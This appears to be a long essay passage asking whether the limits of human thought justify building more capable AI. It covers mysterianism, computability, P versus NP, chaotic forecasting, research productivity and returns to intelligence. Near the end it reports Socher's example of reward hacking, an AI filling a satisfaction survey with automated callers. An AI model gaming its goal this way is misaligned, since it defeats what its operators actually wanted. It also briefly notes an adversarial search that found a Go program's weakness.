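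Boudry and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how easily people could be wrong about hard limits. Alien scientists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds. They conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or the behaviour of atoms unless their brains change. Human brains have changed little since, but people have come to understand both by using mathematics, instruments and one another's help.

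The story shows that we can't infer directly from how brains evolved that some answers are closed to us. It is weaker evidence that nothing is closed, because both its examples are subjects that people did master, and it could not have used one that nobody has ever thought of. Truths beyond every human concept would leave no trace in the history of science, so that history would look like a string of successes whether or not such truths exist.

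Given the variety of tools, Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls something a mystery should show that no possible combination of tools, including those not yet invented, would bring people any closer to solving it. McGinn cannot show this, they argue, without knowing a good deal about consciousness, the human mind and why the two do not fit. If his own theory were true, he could not know that much about consciousness.

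The demand is fair when someone names a particular question and says that human beings will never answer it, as McGinn has. The failures of past science are not enough to support a claim about all future science. But the demand is unfair to someone who says only that some truths are probably closed to us, because she does not claim to know which truths they are, and nobody can survey tools that don't exist. Her position is not paradoxical either, since a person blind from birth can know that she does not know what red looks like.

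Optimists have no proof for their side either. Boudry and colleagues concede that some parts of reality may never be fully represented, and Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything. The two sides disagree about what to expect, but the practical advice for any given question is much the same. After a century of failed attempts, people cannot tell from the failure alone whether the answer is closed to them or merely difficult. They therefore lose little by assuming it is difficult, unless the attempts are very expensive.

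### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that human beings are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch's argument starts from computers. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer, one that can run any program, can do whatever any other computer can do, given enough time and memory. He thinks minds crossed a similar threshold when people became able to create explanations, and that there is no higher kind of mind. If an alien can understand something, its brain does so by a physical process, which a computer could in principle reproduce. Where people run short of speed or memory, they can build machines to supply more. Deutsch therefore denies that a mind could be superhuman in any way other than thinking faster and remembering more.

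Boudry and colleagues suggest the same comparison more cautiously, likening other animals to adding machines and humans to something closer to a universal computer. Hassabis has also described the brain as nearly universal in this sense.

Chomsky objects to Deutsch that "infinite" does not mean "limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but they include none of the numbers between them. This objection works against anyone who infers unlimited progress from endless progress. But Deutsch claims more than endless progress, and the example of English partly supports him, because English speakers can say most of what Greek speakers say. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, distinguishes how people represent the world from what they can represent. Human biology constrains the first, and aliens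 might have theories that no human could read. It does not follow that those theories describe anything in the world that human theories cannot.

The example of numbers is harder for optimists to answer. Mathematicians have proved that there are more real numbers (the points on a continuous line) than finite descriptions, so most real numbers have no finite description in any language. But this limit would apply to every mind that works with finite descriptions, including an artificial one, so it gives no reason to think that other minds could find answers that ours cannot.

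A bigger difficulty for Deutsch's argument is the phrase "with enough time and memory". A laptop carries out at least a billion simple steps a second. Someone who did one step a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to reproduce a single second of its work:

1,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,600,000 seconds a year ≈ 32 years

Computers remove much of this difficulty, but they have their own limits, and some problems have deadlines. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve a problem to preserve the conditions that let them solve problems at all. If they take too long, a problem that was solvable in principle will never be solved.

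Carrying out a computation also differs from understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Someone who worked through an alien's thoughts on paper could reach the alien's conclusion in the same way and have no idea what it meant. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, which a brain could perform. But people cannot install any program they like in their brains. They have to learn, and the universality of computers does not settle whether human learning can reach every concept, which is the question mysterians raise.

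### Questions nobody can ask

McGinn can list his mysteries, but the physicist David Wolpert is more concerned with what people cannot even put into a question. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he calls language perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" ever developed, but stresses how limited it is. He asks whether mathematics, which grew out of language, is deeply limited too. In their reply to the mysterians, Boudry and colleagues rely heavily on mathematics to carry people past the limits of their brains. If mathematics shares those limits, combining it with more instruments may not help.

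In an essay that the Santa Fe Institute excerpted, Wolpert describes his dog, who can sit on command but probably cannot conceive that people made the can holding his food out of rock. The question of how the can was made has never occurred to the dog, so he has never tried to answer it. Dennett and Kriegel's objection applies only to questions that people can ask, so it does not apply to Wolpert's worry.

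His worry is also almost impossible to test, because any example he gave of an inconceivable truth would be one that people can conceive. The essay ends by suggesting two possible ways past such limits: contact with an alien intelligence, or a "hyper-computer" built to investigate what its makers could not comprehend. Either might help, but people would then need a way to tell a profound answer from a meaningless one.

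A problem that humans cannot conceive of could still be important to them, just as a dog can die of rabies without any concept of a virus. But nobody can name such a problem, so it cannot support premise 2.

### What follows for premises 2 and 3

The views differ in what they imply for a consequential problem that people have not managed to solve.

| If this is true | Premise 2: present tools are not enough | Premise 3: only new cognitive tools will do |
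|---|---|---|
| The answer is closed for good | true | false, since no tool in human hands will do |
| Only imaginative understanding is closed | still open, since people may find and use an answer they cannot picture | still open |
| The limits are soft | true if the next step costs more than anyone can pay | doubtful, since more people and money may also work |
| People are universal explainers | true if they lack time, memory or data | true for missing instruments, but reasoning tools only save time and memory |

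The last row matters most for AI. If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand anything that a more capable AI system could. Human limits would then be a reason to build one only because it could reach answers faster, which can still be a strong reason when a problem has a deadline. Even with universal minds, people would still need instruments, as they did to detect stellar parallax.

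McGinn's view is no more encouraging for AI. He wrote that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the kind of closure he had in mind. Our descendants could have much bigger brains and still fail if they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. He could imagine a mind that thought about the brain the way people think about numbers, without relying on either, and that might find the problem easy. To match such a mind, an AI system would have to differ in kind from human minds. On his view, people could not understand its answer, though they might still benefit from it.

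Few of the questions that mysterians consider closed to human minds seem to be consequential problems. McGinn's list includes consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and the nature of knowledge, and doctors can stop an epidemic without settling any of them. Consciousness is the most likely exception, because people may need a theory of it to know which other creatures can suffer, and they could make very large mistakes without one. Even then, an accurate theory might be enough if nobody found it intuitive.

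## Problems that defeat any reasoner

If Deutsch is right that people can in principle work through anything a computer can, people and computers also share the limits of computation. Premise 4, that more capable AI is the tool people need, fails for problems beyond those limits, because AI systems run on computers. Some problems have no general method of solution, others have one that would take too long, and some predictions depend on facts that nobody can get.

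### The halting problem

A user whose screen has frozen may wonder whether the program is still working or has got stuck in an endless loop. The halting problem is to find one procedure that settles this for every program and every input, always correctly and in a finite number of steps. In modern terms, Turing's proof that no such procedure exists goes like this:

1. Suppose that a programmer has written the procedure, and call it HALTS.
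2. She uses it to write a second program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of any program as its input. CONTRARY first runs HALTS to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the result is "it stops", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If the result is "it never stops", CONTRARY stops at once.
4. Now she gives CONTRARY its own text. If HALTS gives the result "it stops", CONTRARY loops for ever. If HALTS gives the result "it never stops", CONTRARY stops.
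5. HALTS is wrong in both cases, so a procedure that is always right cannot exist.

The proof assumes nothing about how fast HALTS is, how much memory it uses or how clever its author was.

HALTS would have been extremely useful. For example, mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A simple program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. HALTS would have settled the question by determining whether that program ever stops.

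But Turing ruled out only a method that works for every program, and engineers often prove that a particular program will stop. The computer scientist Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus without false alarms, yet antivirus software is still useful. Undecidability, the name for this kind of limit, therefore rarely explains why a particular practical problem remains unsolved.

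People sometimes apply a related theorem, proved by the logician Kurt Gödel in 1931, directly to human thought. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects that this would require people to reason without error and only by formal rules, and experiments suggest they do neither. He argues for a different limit that avoids those assumptions: either no computer program could reproduce human thinking, or people have a blind spot about how their own thinking works. He also applies this limit to groups of people and to machines.

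### P and NP

An accountant receives one payment and wants to find a set of unpaid invoices that adds up to exactly that amount. If a colleague suggests a set, she can check it with a few additions. Finding one is much harder, because each invoice may be in or out, so every extra invoice doubles the number of possible sets. Suppose that a very large computer tests a billion billion sets a second:

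| Invoices | Possible sets | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| 70 | about 10²¹ | 20 minutes |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | 2 weeks |
| 90 | about 10²⁷ | 39 years |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 120 | about 10³⁶ | 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more invoices in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A better method helps more. The accountant can split 100 invoices into two halves, list every total that each half can make, and look for two totals, one from each half, that add up to the payment. That takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the computer could finish them in well under a second. But the work still doubles with every two invoices she adds.

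Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of problems for which a fast method can check a proposed answer. The invoice problem is in NP, and nobody knows whether it is in P.

The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, meaning that any answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. The invoice problem is one of the hardest in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every other problem in NP. Charlesworth points out that people have failed for decades to find a fast method for any of these hardest problems, which is strong evidence that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

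If they do differ, the limit applies to brains as well as machines, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in a passage quoted in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The essay adds that two reasoners can face the same limit and still perform very differently. In a year, someone who tested one set of invoices every ten seconds, day and night, could test every set that can be made from 21 invoices, while the computer could do the same for 84 invoices.

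### Forecast horizons

A reasoner with unlimited computing power would still need to know the starting conditions before it could predict what happens next. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, estimates that uncertainty about where the ball is grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's round disks. If somebody knows its position to within the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is:

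10⁻¹⁰ metres × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 metres

That is about the size of a disk, so she can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Scientists call such a system chaotic. Under quantum physics, nobody can measure position and speed together with perfect precision, so there is always some uncertainty, and it grows.

Weather is chaotic too. If the error in a forecast doubles at a fixed rate, the forecast horizon, the time until the forecast becomes useless, is:

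```
horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest useful error ÷ starting error)
```

Suppose a forecaster's starting temperatures are wrong by 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. The error reaches that size after six doublings, so the forecast is useful for six days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend this to 9.3 days, and another tenfold improvement would extend it to 12.6. The limit is soft in that better measurements can extend it, but each tenfold improvement adds the same 3.3 days and is presumably harder to make than the last.

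The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there may be a hard limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In his model, small errors double faster than large ones, so each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecast never reaches past a certain point.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, looked for such a limit with one of the most detailed weather models then in use. They ran it repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions and watched how quickly the forecasts diverged. When the differences were as large as the errors in real measurements, the forecasts had nothing useful in common after 10 to 12 days. With differences a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. An equation fitted the results closely:

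```
rate of error growth = (α × error + β) × (1 − error)
```

The error runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecast is no better than a random guess at typical weather. The term with α describes how existing errors grow in large weather systems, and β is the rate at which small-scale processes such as thunderstorms add new error. Even when the error is almost zero, it grows at the rate β. The researchers therefore expect that improving the measurements more than tenfold would extend the forecast by only hours or minutes.

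*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* put the limit for everyday weather outside the tropics at about two weeks. Useful forecasts then reached about ten days, up from seven some thirty years earlier, so there was still room for improvement. For features less than 200 kilometres across, such as groups of storms, the estimated limit was under three days. These estimates came from comparing a model with itself, so they depend on how closely errors in the model grow like errors in the real atmosphere. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defended it.

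Machine-learning programs such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast now make forecasts by learning from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving equations for the movement of air. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such programs beat the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing.

It is less clear that machine-learning models have moved the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took 732 starting times from 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions until the output of GraphCast, a machine-learning model, matched the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted beyond 30 days. Forecasters can't do this, because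 they would need to know the future weather to choose the starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim presented the result as proof that such starting conditions exist. When they gave the same conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement was never more than 21%, so many of the adjustments had probably been compensating for faults in GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which reduced the error by almost as much as changing the starting conditions had. A close match therefore doesn't show whether the starting conditions or GraphCast had been wrong. It could also come from overfitting, which means tailoring a model to one known outcome without learning anything general. For these reasons, they now say it is uncertain whether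 their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

Another reason the learned programs are a poor guide to that limit is that four recent ones struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest movements of air. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only 2 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own mistakes, which may explain some of the difference.

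A forecast horizon limits predictions of particular events more than predictions of averages. People can say that July in London will probably be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on 4 July next year. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people can reliably predict such statistics for simple chaotic systems, but not for systems whose statistics themselves change chaotically. People can also influence a system without being able to predict its path. A good pinball player can keep hitting the ball back up the table without knowing where it will be after 12 bounces.

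### Why the worst case may not matter

If P and NP differ, no fast method can solve every case of the invoice problem. But an accountant doesn't need to solve every case. If she has 100 invoices for at most £10,000 each, they add up to at most 100 million pence. A program can go through the invoices one at a time and keep a list of every total it can make so far. That takes at most:

100 invoices × 100 million totals = 10 billion steps

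A laptop can do this in about ten seconds. The hard cases involve many more invoices, for amounts hundreds of digits long.

Other hard problems have many manageable cases. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, and it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. For another with 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

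Proteins, which are folded chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, are the best-known scientific example. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis puts a number on the search he considers hopeless: an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes. If a computer had tested a billion billion shapes a second since the universe began, it would have tested:

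10¹⁸ shapes a second × 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds = 4 × 10³⁵ shapes

It would need more than 10²⁶⁴ times as long to finish. But many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be trying every shape either. The forces between the amino acids pull the chain towards some shapes and away from others. Evolution has also favoured chains that fold reliably, which an arbitrary chain might not do.

Hassabis expects this to be common in nature. He reasons that most natural things have a stable structure that has survived over time, so there is probably a pattern that a neural network (a program that learns from examples) can learn. Training the network takes an enormous amount of computing, but once trained, it can narrow the search to a few plausible answers. AlphaFold did this for proteins, and AlphaGo did it for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions.

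Weather forecasting gives some support to his view. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that such estimates were based on searching for past weather almost identical to today's. Neural networks need far less data because they learn general patterns.

None of this shows that P equals NP, and Hassabis suspects that they differ. The P versus NP question is whether a fast method exists that is right in every case, but Hassabis claims only that AlphaFold's answers are close enough to be useful. The difference matters when somebody has to rely on an answer. For the route through 1.9 million cities, mathematicians calculated a length that no route could beat, so they know how close their route is to the shortest. AlphaFold's predictions have no such proof, so biologists who need to be certain of a protein's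 shape still have to test it in the laboratory.

A program can also do well in ordinary cases and fail badly in unusual ones. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was stronger than any professional. He used an odd encircling strategy that researchers had found by having a computer search for the program's weaknesses.

For some problems an approximate answer is worthless. A common type of encryption uses a key of 128 binary digits, and its designers tried to remove any pattern that could guide a search. Testing all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years, and a key with even one wrong digit produces an unreadable message. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. Codebreaking meets the first two conditions, since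 anyone can generate as much data as they want, but it has no measure of success that improves as a guess gets closer.

### A test for future problems

If someone claims that humanity will one day face a problem it can't solve, we can ask whether a reasoner with unlimited time and memory could solve it using every fact that anyone could measure. If two answers would fit all those facts, the information needed to choose between them does not exist, and a more capable AI system couldn't choose either. If the facts are measurable but nobody has measured them, as with the distance to a star before good telescopes, people need an instrument.

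If the facts do settle the answer, the next question is how many steps the best known method would take. If no computer could ever complete that many, the computation is too large for any reasoner. AI might still help by finding a pattern that makes the real cases easier, or an approximation that is good enough. Premise 4 is most plausible when a computer could do the work in a reasonable time and people could not, because the difficulty then comes from the limits of human minds.

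People can easily misjudge which kind of limit they face. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who used protein folding as an example of how steeply the difficulty of real problems can rise. AlphaFold later made useful predictions of protein structure routine. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* argues more generally that a mathematical proof of impossibility applies to the real world only if its assumptions hold there, which nobody can be completely sure of.

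The accountant's problem shows that one task can run into more than one limit. She could not search through the combinations of 100 invoices in her head, while a laptop needs ten seconds to find a set that matches the payment. But there are about 10³⁰ possible sets and only 100 million possible totals, so an average total matches about 10²² sets. No reasoner could work out from the amount alone which invoices the customer meant to pay, so the accountant has to ask the customer.

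## Which important problems are held back by a lack of thinking

The accountant couldn't tell which invoices her customer meant to pay because she lacked a fact, not because she reasoned badly. Important problems can also stay unsolved because people lack data, money or the will to act. Such problems are weak evidence for premise 2, that some consequential problems demand more than people can do with the tools they have. At best they show a need for tools that gather data rather than tools for thinking.

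### The ingenuity gap

Some writers argue that the world's problems are growing faster than people's ability to think of solutions. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon gave this worry its best-known name. He asked whether poor countries could come up with ideas fast enough to cope with shortages of water, farmland and other resources. He defined ingenuity as ideas that people apply to practical problems, and said a society has a gap when it supplies less ingenuity than it needs to keep its people as satisfied as they are now despite a shortage. In a book of the same name (2000), he extended the argument to climate change, financial crises and antibiotic resistance.

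Farmers on drying land might need a crop that survives drought, which takes what Homer-Dixon calls technical ingenuity. They might also need emergency credit and an arrangement to bring in food from elsewhere, which take social ingenuity. He thinks social ingenuity has to come first, because people are unlikely to invent new crops without working markets, universities and governments. He also divides the supply of ingenuity into two stages, thinking of a solution and then delivering it.

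An ingenuity gap can therefore have causes other than a lack of thinking, and even a society with brilliant thinkers could have one. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2000) summary of a talk about the book, Homer-Dixon named five things that can limit the supply of ingenuity. One is the human brain, which struggles to analyse complex systems. The others are market failures, physical obstacles in science, interest groups that block new laws, and changes that come too fast for democracies to reach agreement.

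The idea of an ingenuity gap is also hard to define. A physicist's review on Backreaction, *The Ingenuity Gap* (2008), recommends the book but finds its definition of ingenuity somewhat vague, and *Giving us an earthly chance*, a review in Times Higher Education, makes the same criticism. Homer-Dixon conceded in 1995 that he had no precise measure, and hoped that researchers would one day have the data to predict where gaps would appear. Until they do, people can call almost any failure an ingenuity gap after it has happened.

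### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists have tried to measure something similar. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each new inventor has to study for longer or specialise more narrowly, because nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered. Specialists then have to work together. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped to develop it, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

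Jones looked for the same pattern in about two million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, and the average age at a first invention rose by about eight months per decade. The age figures are the least certain, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and these were not a random sample.

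Jones found that inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and specialized more narrowly but did not start any later, which did not fit the simplest version of the theory. He attributes this to people choosing between fields. If one field demanded many more years of study for the same income, people would go elsewhere, so inventors in that field learn a smaller part of it instead.

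New knowledge can also make old knowledge unnecessary, which reduces the burden. Astronomy students no longer learn to use tables of logarithms.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the result of all this research effort (their Jones is Charles Jones, a different economist). They used a simple equation:

growth rate = number of researchers × output per researcher

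For decades, chip makers doubled the number of components on a chip about every two years. By 2014 they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do this as in the early 1970s, which means each researcher's contribution to the growth rate halved about every ten years. An earlier version of the study, which Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes, put the halving time for the whole American economy at 13 years. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep incomes growing at the same pace. Nintil, a research blog, cites a follow-up study with a similar result outside the United States.

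The equation counts anything that slows growth as lower research productivity. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without going faster, which may be climbing a hill or may have a worn engine. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of crop yields, which Bloom and his colleagues also studied. If scientists bred better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and the scientists would appear to have run out of ideas.

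*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. It follows American firms over 45 years and finds that the average number of patents per unit of research spending rose. In an earlier version of the study, which Asterisk describes, the ratio had risen by about 50% since 1977, though it varied too much for the researchers to be sure of the increase. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. But firms grew less for a given growth in patents than they had before. Asterisk attributes this to markets in which productive firms no longer take business from unproductive ones as easily as they used to.

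Patents are an imperfect measure too, because a firm may file more of them on its lawyers' advice. Jones cited older studies in which patents per researcher had fallen. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short online essay, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them, and that growth has sped up over most of history. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the question as still open because the rival explanations have their own critics.

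Even if Bloom and his colleagues are right, their result supports premise 2 only weakly. Chip makers faced a soft limit, and for decades they kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by hiring more researchers. A society that can't keep doubling its research effort has a reason to want faster thinkers, but this is the argument from speed again, not evidence of a problem that people cannot solve.

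### Problems with a deadline

Slow progress is more serious when time is short. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* distinguishes three reasons why people may be unable to make a discovery: the laws of nature may rule it out, it may be possible in theory but never in practice, or people may not yet have the knowledge or data. The last obstacle is usually temporary, but it becomes permanent if the conditions for research disappear before people overcome it.

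In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Homer-Dixon describes how a society might lose those conditions. Prosperity falls in regions hit by scarcity, people leave, and the government loses its authority. Violence then drives out educated people and money, so the society becomes even less able to solve its problems.

Whether people meet a deadline depends on more than how fast they think:

time to find the answer + time to deliver it ≤ time left

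Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's underground water will run out in 30 years. Its scientists need 12 years to develop crops that use less water, and its farmers then need 25 years to replace their seeds and irrigation, for a total of 37 years. Scientists who worked twice as fast would save six years, and the country would still miss the deadline by a year. It would meet the deadline if the farmers needed only 17 years. The deadline argument gives people a good reason to hurry, but they also have to know which part of the work is causing the delay.

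### If the answer arrived today

One way to find a problem's bottleneck is to imagine that people had a correct written answer and good reason to trust it. The missing answer is the bottleneck if they could then finish the job quickly, but not if most of the work would remain.

The test must limit the answer to what fits in a document, such as a recipe, a design or a draft treaty, and exclude money and consent. Without this rule, the answer to climate change could include a speech that would persuade every voter on Earth, and every problem would count as a lack of knowledge. Homer-Dixon's concept of social ingenuity raises the same difficulty. When a parliament rejects a carbon tax, its members may lack the will to act, or nobody may have thought of a version they would accept.

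We also need to ask whether people could have written the answer without new data, because a document that fell from the sky could include the results of experiments that nobody has done. If people would have needed those results to write it, better thinking would not have been enough.

| Problem | Knowledge still missing | Data and experiments still missing | Money still missing | Agreement and will still missing |
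|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | some | some | a great deal | a great deal |
| Alzheimer's disease | a great deal | a great deal | some | little |
| Preventing nuclear war | some | little | little | almost everything |
| Making AI systems that surpass people act as intended | a great deal | some | some | some |

**Climate change.** In a short piece of fiction, *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, the businessman Alex Friedman (2026) imagines that people spend $15 trillion on a superintelligent machine and ask it how to live longer and more prosperous lives. Its first advice is to stop burning fossil fuels. When they ask how, it repeats their own research, including the estimate that stabilising the climate requires more than $6 trillion of investment a year. Friedman concludes that people have the information they need but lack the willpower to act on it.

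He is largely right about electricity, since engineers know how to build solar farms, wind farms and power lines. But his machine's answer contains nothing new because he wrote it himself. Steel, cement and long flights are harder to clean up. In 2023 the International Energy Agency estimated that about 35% of the emission cuts the world needs by 2050 depend on technologies that were not yet on the market. Knowledge can also reduce how much will people need to act. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, through both research and mass production, and governments that would never have paid the old price then bought them. Being given an answer would help with climate change, but people would still have to do most of the building, paying and bargaining.

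**Alzheimer's disease.** Nobody knows exactly what causes Alzheimer's, so finding the answer would be very valuable. Researchers have known for over a century that clumps of protein build up in patients' brains. The drug lecanemab removes some of these clumps, and in a trial with 1,795 people it slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. This benefit is modest, so the clumps may be only part of the cause.

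If scientists discovered how to make a cure for Alzheimer's today, doctors would still have to test it, manufacturers would have to make it, and somebody would have to pay for it. Those steps might take several years, but medicine has well-established ways of carrying them out. Discovering a cure is harder because the disease develops for ten to twenty years before symptoms appear, doctors can't easily take samples from a living brain, and mice don't get Alzheimer's naturally. Nobody knows whether someone clever enough could find the cause in existing data, and this is the main uncertainty about whether a lack of thinking is holding back a cure.

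**Preventing nuclear war.** People already know how to dismantle nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, and South Africa gave up all its weapons. Some useful knowledge is missing, such as a well-tested way for inspectors to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its secret design. Better warning systems would also help. In 1983, sunlight set off a false alarm of American missiles in a Soviet satellite system. But even a perfect treaty would need signatures from governments that fear their rivals will cheat, and some of those governments think nuclear weapons keep them safe.

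**Making AI systems that surpass people act as intended** is difficult, starting with saying what one wants. In *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher gives the example of a company that tells an AI system to raise customer satisfaction scores at a call centre. The system could send a million automated callers to fill in the form with top marks. Socher describes this as reward hacking, or meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Nobody has a method that reliably prevents it in systems more capable than their makers.

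A correct written method would solve much of the problem, because engineers can copy software at almost no cost and run many experiments as fast as their computers allow. They would still have to persuade every developer to use the method, even if it made systems slower or more expensive. They also can't yet test it on the systems that matter most, which would be much more capable than today's AI, and a method that works now may fail on them.

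### How much intelligence can achieve

In all four cases people would have to do something besides think. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) considers this a decisive objection to the hope that very intelligent machines will quickly solve humanity's problems. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism." He argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading everything scientists have published. Somebody has to do experiments, and living cells grow at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

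Kelly expects simulations to be of limited help. A simulation can run faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, so people have to check it against reality, which takes as long as the process itself. But what it leaves out may not matter. For example, astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that ignore nearly everything about the Moon except its motion.

Reading can also achieve more than Kelly allows. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of researchers had described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while another had found that fish oil had the opposite effects. The two groups rarely cited each other. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 supported the idea. If Jones is right about the burden of knowledge, we should expect more such missed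 connections, because each specialist reads a smaller share of the research. Still, Swanson relied on other people's experiments, and doctors needed a trial to find out whether he was right.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is much more optimistic than Kelly but starts from the same point. In a passage of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. Hiring more pilots achieves little once there are no planes left to fly. He proposes that people should estimate the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task and how soon. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an unofficial online simulator based on the essay, lists the five factors that he thinks limit these returns:

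- experiments take time;
- some problems need data that nobody has;
- some systems are too complex to predict;
- people may resist a change, or have to be involved in it;
- the laws of physics rule some things out.

Amodei nevertheless predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments. Alzheimer's disease is one of his examples, because he thinks that better measuring tools could reveal its cause. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him here. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one divided by the square of the drug's effect. If a drug slowed decline by 50% instead of 27%, a trial could detect the effect with about:

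1,795 × (27 ÷ 50)² ≈ 520 people

But the smaller trial would still have to last long enough for patients who received no drug to get worse, and it might miss a rare side effect. Amodei was less hopeful about politics, where he saw no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace as he expected it to advance health. That fits the result of the test for nuclear war.

Amodei later used the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* to mark the level of capability at which he worries about risks to civilisation. The definition includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

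The most careful reply to Amodei comes from the economist who described the burden of knowledge. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned the phrase about marginal returns into a model. He treats research as a set of tasks and assumes that slow tasks hold back fast ones. In his main example, machines and other equipment account for a third of research spending, and AI suddenly does all of their tasks perfectly and for nothing. Progress then speeds up for two reasons. The tasks that the machines do stop causing any delay, which removes a third of the total, so progress is 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another 1.5 times:

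1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

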